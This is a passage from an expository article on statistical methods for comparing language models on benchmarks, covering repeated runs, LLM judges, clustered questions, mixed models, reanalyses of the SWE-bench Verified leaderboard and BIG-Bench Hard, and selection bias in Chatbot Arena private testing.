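Suppose models A and B answer each of the 500 questions ten times. The log now has 5,000 rows per model, but they still cover only 500 questions. Treating rows that share a question as independent is the same mistake as treating questions that share a passage as independent.

In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to one question is 1/6. Two answers to the same question therefore have a correlation of 1/3, and ten runs have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4. An analyst who pools all the rows gets a standard error half as large as it should be. Averaging the ten scores for each question and treating the 500 averages as the observations corrects this. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025)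 recommends the same for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and uses the correlation between runs on the same question to measure how consistently an agent performs.

Extra runs make the result more precise, up to a limit. In Miller's example, a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the score by a third, but further answers can never bring the total cut above two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Some evaluators instead set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, to zero. Miller advises against this. In a true-or-false version of the same example, a temperature of zero rounds each chance of success to 0 or 1, which removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

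Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the two kinds of variation on real benchmarks. Wang uses "data noise" for the variation from the choice of questions and "prediction noise" for the variation between answers to a fixed question. Wang collected question-level results for many models and compared every pair, more than 100,000 in all. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, the study had around 1,000 answers per model to every question.

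In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from the answers. Wang attributes this to language models learning from similar data by similar methods. The same questions are therefore hard for models with similar overall scores, and subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes most of the data noise. Which kind of noise is larger also depends on temperature. On a code-reasoning benchmark, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

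Evaluators can detect much smaller differences between models by averaging runs. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data cover only tests with right and wrong answers. Wang also did not correct for clusters, so the figures for benchmarks whose questions share passages or templates are probably too optimistic.

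Dependence from repeated runs is the easiest kind to find in a log if each row has a question identifier and a run number. If the developer released only averages or a single run, nobody else can separate the variation between runs from the variation between questions.

### One judge for every answer

When one language model grades all the answers, its biases affect every score. A bias that affects both sides of a comparison equally cancels out, and Kaplan relies on this when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. But a judge that prefers one model's style to the other's shifts every difference between their scores in the same direction.

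Adding questions doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from using a single judge. Suppose the preference between A and B varies across judges with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With one judge, the standard error of a claim about judges in general can't fall below 2 points, even with a million questions. The naive standard error keeps shrinking towards zero, so the confidence interval narrows around that one judge's preference.

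In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Each model judged every match under five wordings of the instructions. With 100 matches, naive 95% intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage of the average over all judges and wordings. With 2,000 matches, only 78% of the intervals contained that average.

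Messing also measured how much each part of a safety evaluation adds to the total variance. Four models answered 36 prompts from the AILuminate benchmark, which gave 141 usable responses. Three judges then classified each response as safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 judgements. The judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for 43.9% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions for less than 5%. The 43.9% figure depends on the statistical model, and rises to 87% if the analyst uses log-odds instead of probabilities.

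In the April 2026 version of the paper, the naive standard error was 43% too small on the safety data and 57% too small on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Kaplan summarises this as standard errors being 40 to 60% too small in typical evaluation pipelines. The correct standard error would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported one, and many narrow wins would no longer be statistically significant.

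Messing's corrected standard errors apply only to claims that generalise beyond the prompts and judges in the study, and on MMLU also beyond the models tested. Someone comparing models A and B has no reason to add the variation between models. The safety figures also rest on three judges, a small number for estimating how judges in general vary, and the 141 responses share 36 prompts. Still, the claim "A is safer than B" is usually meant to hold beyond one judge and one wording, and the naive standard error is much too small for that broader claim.

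Marks can also depend on the order in which a judge sees the answers. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, modelled the scores of three commercial language models as a sequence in which each mark depends on earlier ones. Shuffling the answers and averaging the marks ranked the items reliably when they differed enough in quality, but could give the wrong answer for a difference between two groups.

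An analyst can check for order effects if the log includes the position and batch of each answer. To check whether a judge favours A, the analyst needs other judges or some human marks for comparison. Arawjo's package evalstats uses human marks on a subset of the answers to correct the test, and requires at least 15 such marks.

### Related models

Many systems on a leaderboard share a base model. This helps in a single paired comparison, because related systems tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so subtracting one system's scores from the other's removes more noise. It becomes a problem when each system is treated as one observation. Suppose ten coding agents with a planning step score higher on average than ten without one, and eight of the first ten use the same base model. A test that treats the 20 agents as independent may be measuring the effect of that base model rather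 than the effect of the planning step.

Many SWE-bench submissions share agents or base models, which Qiu mentions as a limitation of the data. Item-level scores are a poor way to detect this, because Wang found that models with similar accuracy tend to succeed on the same questions, so a similar pattern of successes doesn't establish a common origin. The log therefore has to include the base model's name, which for commercial systems often only the developer knows.

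### Which accuracy the claim is about

So far "independent" has had several meanings, and which one a test requires depends on the estimand. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formally distinguished two estimands in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those.

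The score on the page may be the same for both, but the standard error isn't. With a correlation of 0.3 within passages, A's lead of 5 points supports three claims to very different degrees:

| Claim | What must be independent | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better on these 500 questions, and both models always give the same answers | Nothing, since no chance is involved | 0 | Not needed |
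| A is better on new questions about these 100 passages | Questions, once the passage is fixed | 0.0187 | 0.008 |
| A is better on new questions about new passages | Passages | 0.0332 | 0.13 |

The second standard error is smaller than the naive 0.0224 because fixing the passages removes the variation between them. If the models' answers vary between runs, the first claim needs a standard error too, and the runs must be independent.

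An annotation that says only "the observations are independent" could therefore be true for one claim and false for another on the same data. The analyst has to state the estimand first. In the notation of Hoare triples, the precondition and postcondition should name the same population:

    {the 100 passages are independent draws from passages of this kind}
    run the clustered paired test on A and B
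    {the p-value is valid for "A and B are equally accurate on passages of this kind"}

Published error bars often lack a stated estimand. The error bars on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. Wang calls such intervals incorrect, though by Wang's own account they would be right for someone who cares only about those tasks. Messing found that the published intervals did not overlap for 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to the command line, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

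The estimand also affects which groups count as clusters. Qiu divided MATH-500 into 35 cells by subject and difficulty and found a correlation of 0.40 within cells. When each simulated benchmark contained problems from only 12 of the cells, the design effect predicted the extra variation fairly well. When every simulated benchmark had the same mix of cells, the extra variation disappeared and naive intervals had 99% coverage. A test therefore needs to treat correlated groups as clusters only if another benchmark of the same kind could have contained different groups.

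### NIST's mixed models

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

    log-odds that model i answers question j correctly = abilityᵢ − difficultyⱼ

The analysis treats the models' abilities as fixed numbers to estimate and the questions' difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a normal one, whose spread it also estimates. Generalized accuracy is then the average chance of success over the distribution of difficulties. Because every model answers the same questions, all of their results help to estimate how hard each question is.

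The study tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n. It gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation from sampling questions, even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. The formula was valid for generalized accuracy, but running each question several times narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further.

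That extra precision depends on further assumptions. The question difficulties have to follow the chosen distribution, and in the simple version a question that is hard for one AI model has to be hard for all of them. NIST acknowledges that mixed models need more assumptions than averaging does, but notes that they also provide ways to check some of those assumptions. An analyst using a mixed model on the A and B data would have to add a term for each passage, because otherwise the mixed model would treat the difficulties of five questions about the same passage as independent.

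*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared naive intervals, two kinds of bootstrap and Bayesian mixed models. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates that could create spurious differences between models. Resampling whole clusters accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed considerably with the amount of data. On an agent benchmark, the mixed model's estimate of how much reasoning helped was four times less sensitive to the amount of data. An analyst who uses a mixed model therefore gets a more stable answer when data are scarce, but has more conditions to declare in the annotation.

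### How many questions are enough

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions to see how the normal approximation fails in small samples, and built intervals by several methods. Both normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely. With 20 questions, the normal-approximation interval extends past 100% for scores above about 84%.

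For a single model and independent questions, the Wilson interval worked well at every sample size, and Bayesian intervals worked about as well. For a model that gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. With clustered questions, Miller's clustered standard error was also unreliable in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage throughout. But no method is best in every case. Arawjo reports that a Bayesian method for paired right-or-wrong scores gets worse above about 125 items.

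Bowyer and colleagues deliberately do not name a sample size above which the approximation is safe, because it depends on the context. This makes the assumption that "the sample is large enough" awkward to annotate. A program can enforce a minimum. For example, evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, but Arawjo describes that cut-off as only loosely based on simulations.

The program also has to count the right units. With clustered data, the number of passages matters more than the number of questions. McNemar's exact test uses only the questions on which the models disagree. If they disagreed on five of the 500 questions and model A answered all five correctly, the p-value would be 0.0625.

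A valid test may still have low power. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions that a paired comparison needs:

    n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of one difference / (smallest difference of interest)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. To detect a true lead of 3 points for A, with a variance of 0.25, the evaluator needs 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.03², or about 2,180 questions. With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect raises this to about 4,800 questions on 960 passages. Miller's example needs 969 independent questions for the same 3 points, but it assumes a variance of 1/9 and no noise in the answers.

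### What evalci computes and what it takes on trust

Evaluators don't need to program these formulas themselves. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that takes a table with one row per answer and columns for the item, model and score, plus optional columns for the category and run number. The library can also read the output of two common evaluation programs directly.

Its `compare` function runs a paired test and returns the difference, a confidence interval and a p-value. Other functions compute the required number of items, compare every pair of models with a correction for multiple tests, and resample whole clusters to get an interval. Chandrahas checked each routine against an independent implementation or by listing every case, and the bootstrap intervals by simulation. StatWhy does not cover the correctness of the code inside a statistical test, which these checks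 address by testing rather than proof.

Chandrahas reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models. After a correction for comparing all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only overall accuracies were public, so Chandrahas rebuilt each model's results as 14,042 independent right or wrong answers and used an unpaired test. Chandrahas calls three an upper bound on the number of non-significant gaps, because a paired test on the real answers would be more powerful. But this bound depends on the questions being independent. If groups of questions share a source, the standard errors grow and the number could rise.

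The library can't detect whether they do. Its paired permutation test reverses the sign of each item's difference separately, so for A and B it would give a p-value near 0.03. The analyst has to know about the passages, supply their labels and call `cluster_ci`. Tacet, by contrast, would reject a test that ignored declared passages. Chandrahas also notes that evalci can't correct for differences in how the scores were produced, such as each developer testing its own model with its own prompts.

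### Proved, tested and declared

For the conditions in this part of an analysis, the estimand comes first, because the other entries have no definite meaning without it:

| Condition | What could settle it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is about these questions, or about a wider class | The analyst's choice | Declared |
| The code averages repeated runs before it tests them | Analysis of the code | Proved |
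| The test allows for every declared cluster | Comparison of the code with the declarations | Proved, if the declarations are true |
| Both models answered every question equally often | A count of the rows | Tested |
| The interval has the right coverage at this sample size | A simulation with assumed accuracies and correlations | Tested, as far as the assumptions hold |
| Answers within a labelled group are uncorrelated | An estimate from the scores | Tested, with room for error |
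| The judge favours neither model | Human marks on some of the answers | Tested if the marks exist, otherwise declared |
| No unlabelled group of questions shares a source | Knowledge of how the makers built the benchmark | Declared |
| The passages are independent draws from the wider class | Knowledge of how the makers chose them | Declared |

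## What the checks do to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and BIG-Bench Hard

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. In each task, an AI system gets a real bug report or feature request and writes a patch (a change to the repository's code). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the system never sees the tests and solves the task only if its patch passes all of them. Tasks from the same repository may depend on one another, like questions about the same passage, so Abuah declared the repository as the cluster when running Tacet on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

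The leaderboard had 134 submissions, each combining a language model with a scaffold, the software that lets the model read and edit code. Abuah took the ranking to imply one claim for every pair of submissions, or 134 × 133 / 2 = 8,911 claims, because if rank 3 beats rank 4 and rank 4 beats rank 5, then rank 3 also beats rank 5. The analysis covers 468 tasks. It excludes the other 32 because no submission solved them, and a task that both submissions fail does not affect a paired comparison.

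### The smallest p-value that 12 repositories allow

For data of this kind, Tacet uses the cluster sign-flip test, which treats each repository as a single coin toss. Twelve signs have 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations. The strongest possible evidence is that one system does better in all 12 repositories. Only that combination and its mirror image are so extreme, so the smallest attainable p-value is:

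    2 / 4,096 ≈ 0.000488

If the two systems tie in even one repository, or the other system wins one repository by a single task, the p-value at least doubles.

The Bonferroni threshold for 8,911 claims is 0.05 / 8,911, or about 0.0000056. This is 87 times smaller than the smallest attainable p-value, so no claim could pass, however large the difference between the two systems. The benchmark would need tasks from at least 19 repositories for any claim to pass.

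Tacet's budget reaches the same limit, although it doesn't divide α by the number of claims. After five refusals in a row, its threshold has fallen to 0.00039. No p-value from 12 repositories can be that small, so the budget can never recover.

If the claims are ordered from the top of the table down, the budget is useless by the sixth claim, and Tacet refuses all 8,911 claims. The two leaders each solved 396 tasks, which gives a p-value of 1, and the first six comparisons of neighbouring ranks all have p-values of 0.5 or more.

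### How the count depends on order and unit

Abuah ran the same claims in several orders and with two different units:

| Unit treated as independent | Order of the claims | Claims supported, of 8,911 |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Reading order, from the top of the table | 0 |
| Repository | Submission date | 0 |
| Repository | Random, 500 shuffles | Median 28, range 0 to 302 |
| Repository | Strongest evidence first | 6,545 |
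| Task | Reading order | 5,518 |
| Task | Submission date | 7,611 |

The figure of 6,545 is not valid because Abuah sorted the claims by their own p-values, and the error guarantee does not cover any order based on them. With the smallest p-values first, the threshold soon rises close to its maximum of 0.025 and stays there. The 6,545 claims are essentially all those with a p-value below 0.025, with hardly any correction for the thousands of other claims.

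The figure of 5,518 comes from a permitted order but a different test. It uses McNemar's test, which treats all 468 tasks as independent.

The analyst may also use a random order if they fix the shuffle before looking at the results. Some shuffles happen to start with a few very unequal pairs, whose refunds leave more of the budget for later claims. An analyst who tried several shuffles and kept the best would be choosing the order by its results. The size of the stakes matters much less. Abuah varied the share of the budget staked on each claim from 10% to 90%, and the counts of 0 and 6,545 did not change.

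### Nineteen of 26 claims on BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its creators argued that direct prompting, which asks a language model for an answer immediately, underestimates what the model can do. They released one model's answers, those of code-davinci-002, under direct prompting and under step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning first.

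For each task, Abuah turned the argument into the claim that step-by-step prompting beats direct prompting. Before testing the claims, Abuah rescored the released answers and matched the published results at all 22 points where a check was possible. Those points cover 26 tasks with 6,261 questions. Both prompts used the same questions, so Tacet chose McNemar's test for each task. Tacet tested the claims in alphabetical order and supported 19 of the 26.

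The numbers that Abuah reports account for all seven refusals:

| Result on the task | Number of tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting ahead, p below 0.025 | 19 | Supported |
| Step-by-step prompting ahead, p above 0.05 | 2 | Refused |
| Direct prompting ahead, p between 0.025 and 0.05 | 2 | Refused |
| Direct prompting ahead or level, p above 0.05 | 3 | Refused |

Five of the seven claims would fail an ordinary test at the 5% level. Abuah attributes the loss of the other two to the accounting, since their p-values of 0.0474 and 0.0498 are above the budget's ceiling. But direct prompting scored higher on both tasks, so the budget didn't block any claim that the original researchers' data supported. The error theorem allows a more generous refund, which would raise the ceiling to 0.05. Tacet could then support "step-by-step beats direct" on both tasks, even though step-by-step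 prompting scored lower, unless the analyst had turned on the option that checks the direction.

The order of the claims matters less on BIG-Bench Hard than on the leaderboard. Testing them in random orders supported between 14 and 19 claims, because most of the effects are strong and refunds are frequent. The analysis assumes that questions within a task are independent. If a task's makers generated its questions from a few templates, the analyst would need to declare the templates as clusters.

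The choice of unit matters much more for the overall claim that step-by-step prompting is better. Treating all 6,261 questions as independent gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹², while using the 26 tasks as the units gives 0.0000084. Both results support the claim, but 26 coin tosses can't produce a p-value below about 0.00000003, so the p-value of 10⁻¹⁹² greatly overstates the evidence about tasks in general.

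### Whole patches or single tests

The declared unit can also change the question. In the earlier example from Abuah, two models each passed 90 of 100 tests, but one had 15 fully working patches out of 25 and the other had 22. Grouping the tests by patch lowered the p-value from 1.00 to 0.051.

Grouping tests by patch changes what is being compared. Both models in the example passed exactly 90% of their tests. Correcting the sample size for dependence between tests on the same patch could only weaken the evidence, so it could not have turned that difference of zero into a p-value of 0.051. The grouped result, 15 against 22, matters to a developer who can only merge a working patch, while the equal 90% pass rates matter to someone who wants to know how often the code meets a single requirement.

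Large shifts of this kind are rare. Grouping lowered the p-value from above 0.05 to below it in only 11 of Abuah's 4,000 simulated comparisons. The largest of these drops was from 0.31 to 0.038. Abuah generated the checks independently of one another, so these figures are not evidence about real patches on which one bug causes several failures.

Abuah also counted how often the choice of unit arises in eight of the Tacet project's own analyses and nine public benchmarks. In 11 of the 17, each artifact had one outcome, so there was nothing to group. The other six had between 2.53 and 9 outcomes per artifact. None of the 17 measured something its makers hadn't intended, because the established benchmarks build the unit into their scoring code. SWE-bench, for example, requires a patch to pass every test. Declaring the unit is therefore most useful in one-off analyses without such code.

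### How to read zero out of 8,911

The case for taking the refusals seriously is strongest for neighbouring ranks. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently audited the same 134 submissions. They treated tasks as the units, which makes small differences easier to detect, but still found no significant difference at the 5% level within any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty. The smallest p-value was 0.545. The ten best systems all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, so their results differ on only 164. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of neighbours at the top would take about 26,000 similar tasks.

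The same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider spread of scores. Its failure to separate the top systems on SWE-bench Verified therefore reflects how close those systems are, and doesn't depend on Abuah's decision to treat repositories as the units.

That decision matters a great deal for systems whose scores are further apart. According to Liu and colleagues, the submissions solved between 2 and 396 of the 500 tasks. In reading order, Tacet does not accept even the claim that the system with 396 beats the system with 2. That difference is clear without a statistical test, so the zero can't mean that the whole ranking is unsupported.

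Abuah also applied standard corrections to the same p-values. Holm's correction is a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni's. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the ordinary false discovery rate. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure also controls it, no matter how the tests depend on one another.

| Correction | Leaderboard, by task | Leaderboard, by repository | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
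| None (p below 0.05) | 7,835 | 6,987 | 21 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 7,808 | 6,813 | 19 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 7,361 | 2,038 | 15 |
| Holm | 6,616 | 0 | 15 |
| Bonferroni | 6,467 | 0 | 15 |

The Benjamini-Yekutieli result shows that 12 repositories can support a large part of the ranking. The procedure accepts 2,038 claims at a threshold of about 0.0012, so each claim has one of the two smallest p-values the test can produce, 0.000488 or 0.00098. It can accept them because so many claims reach those values together. For controlling the false discovery rate on a finished table, this procedure is better than Tacet's budget, which is meant for claims that arrive one at a time.

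Repositories are the right unit of analysis for a claim about unfamiliar repositories, but a claim about only these 12 may not need to group tasks this way. How much the choice matters depends on how strongly results within a repository are correlated. Qiu estimated this correlation at only about 0.03 for SWE-bench Verified, but Django supplies 46% of the tasks. If the differences between two systems had the same correlation, Django alone would roughly quadruple the variance and double the standard error. Treating tasks as independent would then understate the uncertainty, although the sign-flip test is probably stricter than necessary.

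Abuah simulated 2,000 leaderboards of six equally good systems. The tasks came from 12 clusters of unequal size, and each system did better on some clusters than others by chance. With tasks as the units of analysis, the Bonferroni correction still gave at least one false positive on 66% of the leaderboards, and Tacet's budget did so on 50%. With clusters as the units, both figures were below 2%. Because Abuah built the cluster effects into the simulated data, the result shows how often such effects could cause false positives but doesn't measure how strong they are on the real leaderboard.

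Abuah acknowledges that the claims in both case studies are reconstructions, made when the results were already public, so neither study shows the guarantee at work. Abuah also acknowledges not verifying the hypothesis that each p-value stays valid given the results of earlier claims. When Abuah shuffled which submissions had solved each task, so that no real differences remained, claims still passed the opening threshold of 0.0125 about 1.6% of the time. Abuah attributes the excess to correlation between systems that attempted the same tasks. A failure of the hypothesis can't have caused false positives in the runs that supported no claims, but it would weaken the evidence for the 19 successes on BIG-Bench Hard.

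Without a measured false-refusal rate for Tacet, we also can't tell how much of the zero is due to weak evidence and how much is due to an overly strict checker.

### Which claims a leaderboard makes

Abuah infers the 8,911 claims from the order of the leaderboard, since nobody wrote them down. The full set even includes 36 pairs with equal scores, which Abuah keeps because the table prints one name above the other. The leaderboard's maintainers could say that it only sorts scores, and that a higher score on these tasks is a fact. But Liu and colleagues note that people often read the ranks as an ordering when they choose models or report research, and those readers do treat a higher rank as evidence of a better system.

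On a narrower reading, the table implies only that each system beats the one directly below it, which gives 133 claims. Two have repository-level p-values below 0.05, fewer than the six or seven that a valid 5% test could produce by chance, and Tacet supports neither. The Bonferroni threshold for 133 claims is 0.00038, still just below the smallest attainable p-value, so no claim could pass it.

A buyer who compares only a shortlist of systems runs fewer tests, so the Bonferroni threshold is less strict, even though the evidence for any one pair is the same. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, which gives a threshold of 0.00055. A system that did better than another in all 12 repositories would pass.

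Liu and colleagues suggest that leaderboards publish tiers instead of ranks. They start each tier with the best remaining system and add the systems below it until one differs significantly from the tier's leader. This gives tiers of 8, 12 and 10 systems for the top thirty, or two tiers of 19 and 11 after Holm's correction. Of the 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differ significantly without a correction and 41 with one. Systems in the same tier may still differ in quality, because failing to detect a difference does not show that two systems are equal. A system can also be indistinguishable from both its neighbors when they differ significantly from each other, so no set of tiers captures every comparison.

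A benchmark paper can avoid much of this dispute by stating its claims. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 coding tasks and reported that the top two, at 67.3% and 63.7%, did not differ significantly. It also grouped three models with scores of 32–34% as statistically indistinguishable. Seven models make only 21 pairs. The tasks come from 87 projects, so a test that treated projects as the units would avoid the limit imposed by SWE-bench Verified's 12 repositories.

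A claim that "A beats B" must also specify what A and B are. Liu and colleagues found that submissions using the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 168 to 317 tasks, depending on the scaffold. That range of 29.8 percentage points is more than three times the 8.8-point spread of the top thirty. Only 61 of the 134 submissions carry a single usable model tag. An annotation for this leaderboard would therefore have to name the model, the scaffold and the version of each. Otherwise, readers could mistake a valid p-value for two submissions for a result about two models.

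### The benchmark's current standing

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). Some tests reject correct patches, for example by requiring a function name that the task never mentions. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for some tasks, which suggests that the models had been trained on those tasks.

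OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the company withdrew this advice in July 2026, after finding that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with a record of its audits, leakage checks and remaining uncertainty. OpenAI published its findings without labels for individual tasks, so an analyst can't repeat the 8,911 comparisons on only the tasks that OpenAI judged sound.

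Researchers still use the old results. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) uses data from 107 SWE-bench Verified submissions. The submissions that Abuah and Liu and colleagues analysed date from 2023 to 2025, so their results describe a historical record rather than the systems available now.

Neither Tacet nor McNemar's test can detect these flaws. A broken task that both systems fail doesn't affect the comparison, because a paired test ignores it. A broken task distorts the comparison when one system solves it because its model remembers the hidden requirement. The test counts that task as a win, and the p-value can still be valid for the claim that one system solves more of these tasks. To claim that the system writes better code, an evaluator would also have to declare that neither model gained an advantage from seeing the solutions. For most commercial models,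 only the developer has the training data needed to check this.

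## Comparisons chosen after the results are seen

An evaluator can choose the right unit, clusters and test and still report a misleading p-value if the scores influenced which comparison they reported. Suppose A and B are equally good, and an evaluator compares them on the 500 questions in five prompt formats. For simplicity, assume the five results are independent. The chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. A reader who sees only the test with the low p-value will assume that the false-positive rate is 5%.

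The arithmetic of the reported test is correct. However, its p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large in one comparison chosen beforehand, and the reported gap is the largest of five. With a standard error of 2.24 points, A's largest lead across five formats averages 2.6 points, even though the models are equal. If the earlier p-value of 0.025 were the smallest of five, the chance of getting one that small would be 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%.

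Abuah points to post-selection inference, a branch of statistics that makes such corrections in harder cases by computing probabilities given that the selection took place. But to make the correction, analysts need to know what rule they used to select the comparison, and they often don't know it.

### Selection, forking paths, stopping and tuning

The evaluator in the example ran five tests and hid four. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes a common version of this practice, where researchers test various ideas against a benchmark and publish only the most promising. If they disclosed every attempt, readers could apply a Bonferroni correction.

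In Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths, an evaluator can raise the false-positive rate while running only one test, which leaves no list of tests to correct for. The evaluator might look at the five pairs of scores, see that A's lead is largest in the fourth format, think of a good reason why that format is the fairest, perhaps sincerely believing it, and test only that format. If the standard errors are equal, the largest gap has the smallest p-value, so the false-positive rate is again 22.6%.

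Evaluators who pay for every answer also have a reason to stop early. If an evaluator compares two equally good models, tests after every 100 questions up to 500, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the result is a false positive about 14% of the time. If the evaluator tests after every question and has an unlimited supply of them, a false positive is certain eventually.

Repeated tuning on one test set can do the most damage, because each choice builds on earlier ones. If 100 sets of random answers are scored on the same 500 yes-or-no questions, the best set will match the answer key on about 56% of them. Reversing the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then taking a majority vote of all 100 sets, gives a score of about 64%, with a p-value below one in a billion. The same vote would score 50% on new questions. A developer who merges every prompt change that raised the score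 on one test set exploits luck in the same way, although some of the changes may be real improvements.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by how often users prefer their answers, adjusted for the strength of their opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site using records of about two million contests between models, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also scraped 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 to find unreleased models. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

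"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some developers tested many private model variants at once on Chatbot Arena and did not have to publish the scores of the ones they dropped. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on the site's vision leaderboard. Google tested ten, and no academic lab tested any.

A developer who publishes only the best of several scores will on average publish one that is too high, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues simulated this gain but give two different figures: about 100 points from ten variants in the summary of findings, and about 50 points from 20 variants in the description of the simulation. They also submitted the same model to the real site twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with error bars of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions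 of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, but some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, and that the scores of the identical models agree within their error bars. By its own analysis, testing 50 variants raises the best score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the effect fades as new votes arrive. It adds that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for.

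The operators are right about the simulation, but the same calculation fits both the experiment and their own figure. The best of several identical models scores too high by the standard error of one score times a factor that grows slowly with the number of models: 0.56 for two, about 2.0 for 27 and about 2.2 for 50. If the error bars in the experiment are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high. More votes reduce the standard error, which would explain the operators' lower figure of 11 points. Overlapping error bars don't refute the criticism, because picking the best score turns this noise into a higher published score.

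LMArena promised that if a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes. If the score still includes 2,000 votes from the testing period, the fresh votes only halve the bias on average. Using fresh votes alone would remove it.

Private testing also lets a developer find a model that really is better, which the operators consider a benefit. The software developer Simon Willison replied that they had left out the most interesting point, that vendors can submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the winner. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time.

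Developers can also tune models to the Arena, even though users keep writing new prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% recurred word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model in which Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data. As that share increased, the model's win rate against a fixed rival on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

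### Cheap reruns and what to fix in advance

More and more studies use language models as participants in psychology experiments. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that selection is a greater danger in these studies than in studies of people. Another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and researchers can vary the model, the prompt, the temperature, the rule for retrying failed answers and much else.

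To show the effect, Vaccaro tested whether language models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number seen beforehand. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1 on an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could pick versions that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or a shift away from the anchor.

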